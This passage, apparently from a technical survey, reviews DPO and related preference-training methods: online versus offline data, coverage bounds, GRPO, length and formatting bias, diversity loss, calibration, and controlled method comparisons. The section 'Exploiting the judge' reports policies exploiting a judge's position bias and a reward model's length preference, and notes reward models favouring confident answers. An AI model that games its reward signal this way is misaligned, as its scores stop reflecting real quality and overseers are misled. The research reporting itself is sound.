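| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Both methods used the same loss, settings and number of updates. Besides being fresher, the online pairs contained answers that differed more, because they were the best and worst of 25 rather than two random ones. But Tang and colleagues found that larger differences alone didn't help offline training.

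The paper's preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. For example, whether a summary covers the main point may depend on a few features, while writing the summary requires a choice at every word. If so, a limited number of comparisons can be enough to learn a good judge. Online training then looks for the best policy under that judge, which limits the search to policies that are best for some fairly simple judge. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but correspond to complicated, wrong rewards. Online training therefore rules out more of the wrong policies, even though it adds no information.

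Shi and colleagues' example, in which only 10 of 10,000 features affect the reward, is an extreme case of such a gap. Tang and colleagues' accuracy figures also support the explanation, because judges learned the labels better than policies of the same size did, but the judges could read both answers together, which may account for some of the difference. A judge can evidently help a model that writes better than it does. In another test by Guo and colleagues, PaLM 2-S learned from the verdicts of the smaller PaLM 2-XS and beat offline DPO 59% of the time on helpfulness.

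One objection to this explanation is that reward models are usually at least as large as the policy, so they aren't obviously simple. It holds only if training finds a simple rule even when the network could represent a complicated one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports more support for this explanation than for rivals such as better regularisation and easier optimisation, but does not claim to rule them out completely.

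### Coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* explains the gap by coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers that a trained policy might give. A reward can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a rare answer. Suppose it is right about every answer except one, which has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and is overrated by 10. The average error over the reference policy's answers is 0.01. If training raises that answer's probability to 0.5, the average error over the new policy's answers is 5. The error grows 500-fold because the answer has become 500 times as likely.

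The paper's guarantees depend on the largest such ratio, C:

shortfall from the best policy ≤ constant × C × √(mean squared reward error)

For DPO, C must cover every policy that training could return, because the loss doesn't limit how often the policy gives answers outside the pairs. The paper calls this global coverage. Online RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so C only has to cover policies within a certain divergence of the reference. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, that divergence is at most 2R/β.

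The online guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it can be very weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the exact solution lets an answer become up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely. According to the paper, limiting the divergence can still leave C exponentially large.

To test the theory, the researchers took only the KL penalty from online training. Their hybrid preference optimisation computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and also samples new answers, without labels, to measure and penalise the divergence. (Its abbreviation, HyPO, is also the name of an unrelated method by Yuan and colleagues.) With Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. Unlabelled samples contain no information about what people prefer, so some of the benefit of online training probably comes from limiting drift. The hybrid method still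 did worse than PPO, which suggests that the judge's verdicts on new samples matter too.

### How often to refresh the answers

Lanchantin and colleagues compared refresh rates by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. For mathematics problems, a program checked each final answer, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect sample. For open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, a reward model picked the best and worst samples. The offline runs used samples from the starting model, scored the same way.

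They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge for the last two. Each column comes from models trained on that kind of task:

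| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only about half of the gain in mathematics and a quarter of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO on most measures, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless. In mathematics, even answers up to 100 updates old were good enough. On open-ended requests, training at s = 100 was too unstable to use. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, so the model would have gone through all of them about three times between refreshes. β was also ten times smaller than in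 mathematics, which may have let the model drift from its old answers faster.

The similarity between online DPO and GRPO is less surprising than it looks. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference at every refresh. In online training, the reference is then always a copy of the current policy, both log-ratios are zero, and the gradient weight stays at 0.5:

∇L_DPO = −(β/2) · [ ∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r) ]

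When GRPO samples one correct answer y_c (reward 1) and one incorrect answer y_r (reward 0), it subtracts the average reward of 0.5, which leaves +0.5 and −0.5. Apart from its own small KL penalty, its gradient is −½ · [ ∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r) ]. GRPO and online DPO push the policy in the same direction, and β only changes the size of the step. Without updates to the reference model, online DPO in mathematics tended to collapse into very short answers and lose accuracy.

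Other changes to the loss had little effect. Training on every pair of correct and incorrect samples didn't noticeably help, nor did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers, a standard fix for likelihood displacement, didn't help either, because the chosen answers' log-probabilities hardly fell in these runs.

Semi-online training also makes better use of hardware. Sampling is slow, and a fully online run has to generate new answers before every update. With a larger s, one group of processors can generate all the answers for the next s updates in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and 8 or 16 more for sampling. Ordinary DPO on an existing dataset needs no sampling.

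### Models that learn more from stored answers

Fresh samples aren't always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds. In each round they used either the stored answers from UltraFeedback, most of which other models had written, or samples from the model itself. The reward model PairRM labelled both kinds. These are some of the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

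| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored answers, then own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own samples in both rounds | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always gained more from training on its own samples than on stored answers. Zephyr did best when trained on stored answers first and then on its own samples. Phi-2 gained almost nothing from either.

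Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and only later benefits from better answers close to its own. To choose the training data, they have the judge compare the model's samples with the stored answers, and train on whichever set wins more often. Llama 3's samples won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of training on stored answers, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own samples became the better choice. The test failed when Zephyr was instead trained first on its own samples. Its samples then won 58% of comparisons, but training on stored answers helped more in the second round.

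The Zephyr result is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' failure to improve a policy using better answers from another source. Their replacement answers all came from one highly trained policy, while UltraFeedback's come from many models and vary widely, which may be why Zephyr benefited more. The Zephyr result also suggests that a weak model's own samples contain too few good answers for a judge to find.

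### Errors that build up between rounds

An iterative run that updates its reference can carry a judge's mistakes into later rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. After each round, the new policy became the reference, and a reward model ranked its samples. To imitate errors, Fu and Xue swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a fixed share of the pairs. They then had GPT-4.1-nano compare the trained model's answers with the SFT model's.

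Their remedy is to build the next reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from the preference pairs. The last column gives the win rate with this merged reference:

| Swapped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
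| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Ordinary iterative DPO kept improving when no labels were swapped, but peaked in the second round when 10% were. Fu and Xue attribute the later decline to errors accumulating in the reference. But merging helped by 7 points even with no labels swapped, so it probably does more than average out those errors. Updating the reference weakens the pull towards the SFT model, and including older policies may offset this by keeping the reference closer to that model. The study covers one small model and doesn't separate these effects.

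### Exploiting the judge

Online training favours answers that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Tang and colleagues randomised the order of the answers when they trained their judges, but a slight preference for one position remained, and the online runs easily exploited it. They solved this by scoring every pair in both orders. Their judges also became less accurate as training went on, because the policy's answers became less like those the judges were trained on.

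Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model favoured long answers, and the policy's answers to open-ended requests generally grew longer during online training. They partly compensated by choosing the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward. Training on these requests almost doubled the AlpacaEval win rate but reduced MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed in mathematics problems with an exact checker, the model scored 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

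A stronger judge helps, but running it on every sample may be expensive, since Guo and colleagues estimate that a visible change in behaviour takes about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples. They also ran online DPO with a fixed reward model, trained on PaLM 2-L's labels, as the judge. The resulting model won less than 30% of comparisons with the version trained using PaLM 2-L itself as the judge.

### Answers the model doesn't sample

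A judge can only rank the answers the model samples. If a good kind of answer has a probability of one in 1,000, two samples will include it for about 0.2% of prompts, and 25 samples for about 2.5%. With 10,000 similar prompts and 25 samples each, about 250 examples would appear, and training on these could make the answer more common in the next round. Over repeated rounds, a rare answer can become one the model regularly produces. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear in those 250,000 samples.

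The same problem affects tasks with exact checkers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mixed training, about half of the mathematics problems in each batch produced no usable pair, and so no training signal, because the model's samples were either all correct or all wrong.

Answers that sampling misses matter more when β is small, because the best policy can then favour much rarer answers. The number of samples needed to find them grows exponentially as β shrinks.

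Exploration bonuses try to shorten this search by encouraging unfamiliar answers. The best-known example is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie, Foster and colleagues proposed in 2024. It adds one term to the online DPO loss:

L_XPO = L_DPO + α · log π(ỹ), where ỹ is a sample from the reference policy

Minimising the extra term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others. Averaged over many samples, the term falls as the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) grows. The DPO loss counteracts this effect where comparisons have already shown that the typical answers are better. If they haven't shown which answers are better, the model generates different ones and the judge ranks them.

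The case for XPO is mainly theoretical. Xie and colleagues proved that it can approach the best policy with a manageable number of comparisons even if the starting model rarely gives the best answers. The proof assumes an exact solution to the optimisation problem at each step, which neural network training does not provide. In preliminary experiments with language models, XPO needed less data than versions of DPO without the bonus. The bonus encourages rare answers whether they are good or bad, and most rare texts are nonsense, so α has to stay small enough for the model to keep writing sensible answers.

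## Changes in length, style, diversity and calibration

Preference training often changes a model in unintended ways. The trained model tends to write longer and less varied answers than the SFT model it started from, and it can be more confident in them than its accuracy justifies. These changes come partly from the loss, partly from the preference pairs and partly from the judge that labels the pairs or scores the results.

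### How a small difference in length grows

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied two datasets in which annotators slightly favoured longer answers:

| Dataset | Average chosen answer | Average rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens |

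One study ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. The chosen answers in the data were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

DPO's optimum accounts for part of this growth. Suppose the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often, and annotators prefer the long one 55% of the time. The difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. These preference pairs shift the policy towards long answers, and β in the loss determines how far. The optimal policy writes a long answer 60% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05.

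Models trained with DPO can also write answers longer than almost any in the preference pairs. Park and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward. Length had little or no correlation with that reward on the dataset's answers, but it explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on new answers from the trained models. The DPO loss compares only stored answers, so it can't correct a bias that appears only in new ones. Geng and colleagues also saw a model go far beyond its training examples when they trained it to prefer three headings to two and it wrote 81.

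Some of the correlation between length and implicit reward on new answers, however, arises because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. The tokens a policy samples are on average more likely under that policy than under the reference, so longer samples tend to get higher implicit rewards even if the policy has no preference for length. For example, if the average log-ratio is 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer has a total of 5 and a 200-token answer has 10.

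### Penalising length in the loss

To counter the growth, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

maximise E[ r(y) − α|y| ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The same derivation as for DPO then gives a loss with one extra term:

L = − log σ( β log [ π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c) ] − β log [ π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r) ] + α( |y_c| − |y_r| ) )

With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5, so the pair's initial gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, since they can't have chosen it for being longer.

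With the length penalty α set to 0.01 for dialogues and 0.05 for summaries, the average answer was only slightly longer than the SFT model's. At the same β, the penalty did not significantly change win rates judged by GPT-4. Penalised models trained with a small β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, with win rates up to 20% better on dialogues and 15% better on summaries.

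The penalty also changed how training progressed. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Further training increased the length and the KL divergence without raising the win rate. The penalised model improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO's early gains came largely from GPT-4's preference for long answers.

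SimPO divides a response's log-likelihood by its length instead of adding a length penalty. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is itself sensitive to length, and changes how the loss computes likelihoods. It reports that this variant shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. A length penalty targets only length, so it doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for headings or lists.

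### Judges that favour length and formatting

A judge's length bias can affect both the labels on the pairs and the final evaluation. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. This doesn't prove bias, because better models may also write more. Dubois and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the length of one model's answers through the prompt alone.

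Park and colleagues note that people often rate eloquent, well-formatted answers more highly even when they are less helpful. The Arena-Hard tests by Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting together, so they don't show the effect of either alone.

### Absolute scores and preference pairs

A reward model gives each answer a score, but DPO uses only the order of the two scores in a pair. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, tested whether discarding the scores adds to length bias. Their reward model, ArmoRM, had been trained to counteract such bias. DPO and SimPO learned which answer in each pair ArmoRM scored higher. REBEL, which also uses pairs, learned the difference between the scores. QRPO, the paper's own method, learned from each answer's score separately.

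QRPO first converts a score into a quantile q, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. For typical answers from the reference policy, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum Z, which cancels in DPO, then has a known value, β(e^(1/β) − 1). This allows a loss on single answers:

L_QRPO = ( q − β log Z − β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] )²

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. An answer that beats 90% of the reference policy's answers has a target implicit reward of 0.13, meaning it should become 3.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An average answer, with q = 0.5, has a target of −0.27, meaning it should become about 15 times less likely.

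Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and examined the best ones. With DPO, the implicit reward rose with answer length. SimPO's answers were shorter overall, but its implicit reward rose just as steeply. QRPO and REBEL showed much less of this trend. REBEL compares two answers, as DPO and SimPO do, so pairing alone doesn't cause the length bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that reducing ArmoRM's scores to binary labels discards its correction for length.

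The loss could also be responsible. QRPO and REBEL both use a squared error with a finite target, while the margins in DPO and SimPO can grow without limit. Testing IPO, which has a finite target but uses binary labels, could help separate the two explanations.

A model with less length bias by this measure can still write long answers. On UltraFeedback, the QRPO model based on Llama had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 65.6% but a length-controlled one of 49.8%, which suggests that its answers were much longer than the baseline's. DPO's win rates were 34.3% raw and 39.4% length-controlled.

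### How much variety each stage removes

Researchers usually measure diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their meanings. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the average distance between pairs of embeddings is the diversity score. If all the answers mean the same thing, the score is 0.

The Vendi score converts such similarities into an effective number of different answers. If 16 samples form two equal groups, with identical answers within each group and unrelated answers across them, the score is 2. If one group has 15 answers and the other has one, the score is about 1.3.

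Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used these measures on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, coding and story writing. The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources and answer directly. The table shows how the diversity score changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score:

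| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity left after SFT in Think and more than a third in Instruct. Diversity rose slightly after DPO on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

SFT removed more diversity than DPO in both cases, so the results don't support blaming DPO alone. The loss from SFT was largest when its examples came from just two teachers. But more SFT can also restore diversity. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, and its broader data recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think SFT stage had removed. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity but were much less accurate.

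Karouzos and colleagues say DPO changed Think less because both answers in a pair were already close to what the model usually wrote, which made the gradients small. The DPO loss makes this explanation doubtful, because every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5 regardless of the SFT model. Think may have had less variety left to lose. The two DPO datasets also differed, so the starting model alone may not explain the contrast.

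Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Others attributed lost variety in reasoning to SFT and lost variety in stories to DPO. The Olmo results suggest that these studies could all be right about their own models, since the amount of diversity lost at each stage depends on the training data.

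The loss of variety was mainly in meaning. On story prompts, the diversity score fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Whether lost variety means lost reach

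A model's answers can become less varied because it no longer makes certain mistakes. To separate this from a real loss of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. By this measure, 83% of the overall drop remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics problems. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, one of the coding tests, because most of the lost variety there had consisted of errors.

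The models could still solve about as many GSM8K problems after losing variety. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the final Think model 93% of the time, but every model in the study solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training mainly changed how often a correct answer appeared, as expected if it redistributes probability among answers the model can already produce.

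Repeated sampling became less useful, though. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think's accuracy was already close to the maximum, and its 16 answers were so alike that they gave almost no independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer reduced every model's accuracy because a model often repeated the same misconception across its answers.

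For stories and opinions, the data can't show whether a model has lost the ability to produce a kind of answer or just produces it less often. If the answer's probability falls from 10% to 1%, the chance that it appears at least once in 16 samples falls from 81% to 15%. A user would probably think it had disappeared, though 500 samples would almost certainly include it. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% becomes roughly 80% and 20%. All the models used this setting, so the comparison is fair, but the scores understate the variety available at a temperature of 1.

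Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, but this didn't restore diversity, which stayed about the same on nearly every task. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Its confidence can mean several things:

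- **Token probability** is the probability the model gives to an answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question.
- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very high".
- **Preference confidence** is the probability that annotators would choose one answer over another, which DPO computes as σ(margin).

The probability a model gives an answer, the confidence it states, and its estimate of whether annotators will prefer its explanation can all differ. For example, a model might give answer B a probability of 0.99, write that it is 80% sure, and estimate a 60% chance that annotators will prefer its explanation.

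The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × | accuracy − average confidence |

Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Weighted gap |
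|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 55% | 0.01 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 76% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.14, mostly because the model is right on only 76% of the answers it is nearly certain about.

A low ECE doesn't mean a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

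### Calibration before and after training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF appeared very miscalibrated, unlike the base models in the same study. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the same change in GPT-4. The average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF, so the loss of calibration didn't come from a loss of accuracy.

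Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions on MMLU questions. They computed ECE from the probabilities of all four options:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
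| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but made calibration worse in all six models. The chat format added slightly to the calibration error. These comparisons cover all training after the base model, so they don't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

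Stated confidence was even worse calibrated. For Llama 3.1 8B in the chat format, ECE was 0.51 when the model gave a percentage and 0.44 when it chose a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, including those the model would not have picked, so some of this error comes from the model endorsing several incompatible answers. This may explain why their result differs from earlier research they cite, which found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with RLHF.

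Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in meanings rather than tokens. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated.

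A direct comparison of training methods comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with SFT, DPO or GRPO, using the same data from seven benchmarks. These are the averages:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

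Xie and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. But it reduced expected calibration error (ECE), which they attribute to higher accuracy, since this brings an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its confidence. The accuracy gain of 3.1 points could account for about two thirds of the drop in ECE.

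The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this isn't a test of DPO straight after SFT. The SFT data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, which directly trained the confidence the researchers measured on some tasks. Ordinary SFT may not have the same effect. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that SFT often raised token probabilities even where answer quality fell.

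### Where the overconfidence comes from

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the loss used in pretraining favours calibration. Suppose a group of questions each have two possible answers, and a model gives one answer a probability of 70% when it is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces it to 0.673. Training therefore tends to remove this kind of error, at least where the model can tell in advance how likely each answer is.

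A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. If one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, always giving the first earns an average reward of 0.60, whereas giving the two in calibrated proportions earns 0.52. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, a policy that starts with these calibrated probabilities should move to 92% and 8%, although the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. Because this overconfidence comes from the objective, it would remain even with perfect labels.

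Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a similar cause, which they call preference collapse. After training, the chosen answer's share of the pair's total probability exceeds the share of people who prefer it. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The preference probabilities implied by DPO can also be too high. With one label per pair, for example, DPO can reach a margin of 3, which implies that 95% of annotators prefer an answer even if only 73% do.

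Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, so policies trained with them learn to sound confident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to a similar fault in benchmarks. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score.

### Repairing calibration

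The simplest way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's token scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. At T = 2.5, for example, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 76% and 24%. In the 2022 RLHF experiment, using T = 2.5 throughout largely fixed calibration on several tests.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence when it is applied to a single confidence score for each answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied it to the stated confidence of a model trained with reinforcement learning on medical questions. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed confidences from a range of 50% to 100% into one of 50% to 62%. Because the ranking stayed the same, the model was no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

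Token-level temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence, because it changes how often the model samples each meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that fitting a single temperature improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Choosing the temperature T normally requires questions with known answers. Without them, T can be chosen to match the trained model's confidence to the base model's, which is usually better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) shows that simple matching makes the trained model underconfident because of questions on which the two models give different answers. If the base model is right 65% of the time and the trained model 75%, copying the base model's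 confidence leaves the trained model's confidence 10 points too low.

Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tune the preference-trained model on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table compares this calibration-aware fine-tuning with temperature scaling. In each cell, the first figure is the ECE on similar questions and the second is the ECE on science questions from a different benchmark:

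| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning gave the lower error in every case but one, where the two methods were about equal. It barely changed win rates on AlpacaEval, so the models kept most of what they had gained from preference training. A more intensive version raised the Llama model's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on those questions was 0.090. On the science questions, the more intensive version was no more accurate than the lighter one.

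A fourth model in the study, Vicuna-7B, had an ECE of 0.142 before repair. Xiao and colleagues describe it as trained with RLHF, but they also say its developers fine-tuned it on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which is SFT. If it was trained only with SFT, its error is further evidence that a model can become overconfident without preference training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a way to improve calibration without further training. They showed each model an answer either as its own or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. This drop in confidence is a little surprising, since RLHF can also make models too ready to agree with users.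 The method changes the confidence a model reports when asked, but not its answers.

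## Controlled comparisons and current training recipes

Papers that introduce a preference method usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and tuning. A few newer studies hold most of these fixed and change one at a time. These studies, and the scores that some developers publish for each stage of training, give a better idea of how much the choice of method matters.

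### The OXRL study

The broadest of these comparisons is the OXRL study of March 2026, in which Li implemented 51 training methods in one code base and did about 240 training runs. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. The study also included KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, and SGRPO, a version of GRPO that sampled four answers to each problem.

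These are accuracies on GSM8K's test problems:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT beat every offline preference method, and SGRPO beat SFT. At 7 billion, SFT barely improved on the starting model, and SimPO went from last place to first.

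Li then tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on other tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. Chance alone could produce that spread on 5,000 problems, so the order of the methods on MATH means little. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models averaged 59.0% to 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation for the general reasoning results is that training on grade-school mathematics hardly affected the scores, so there were no gains to compare.

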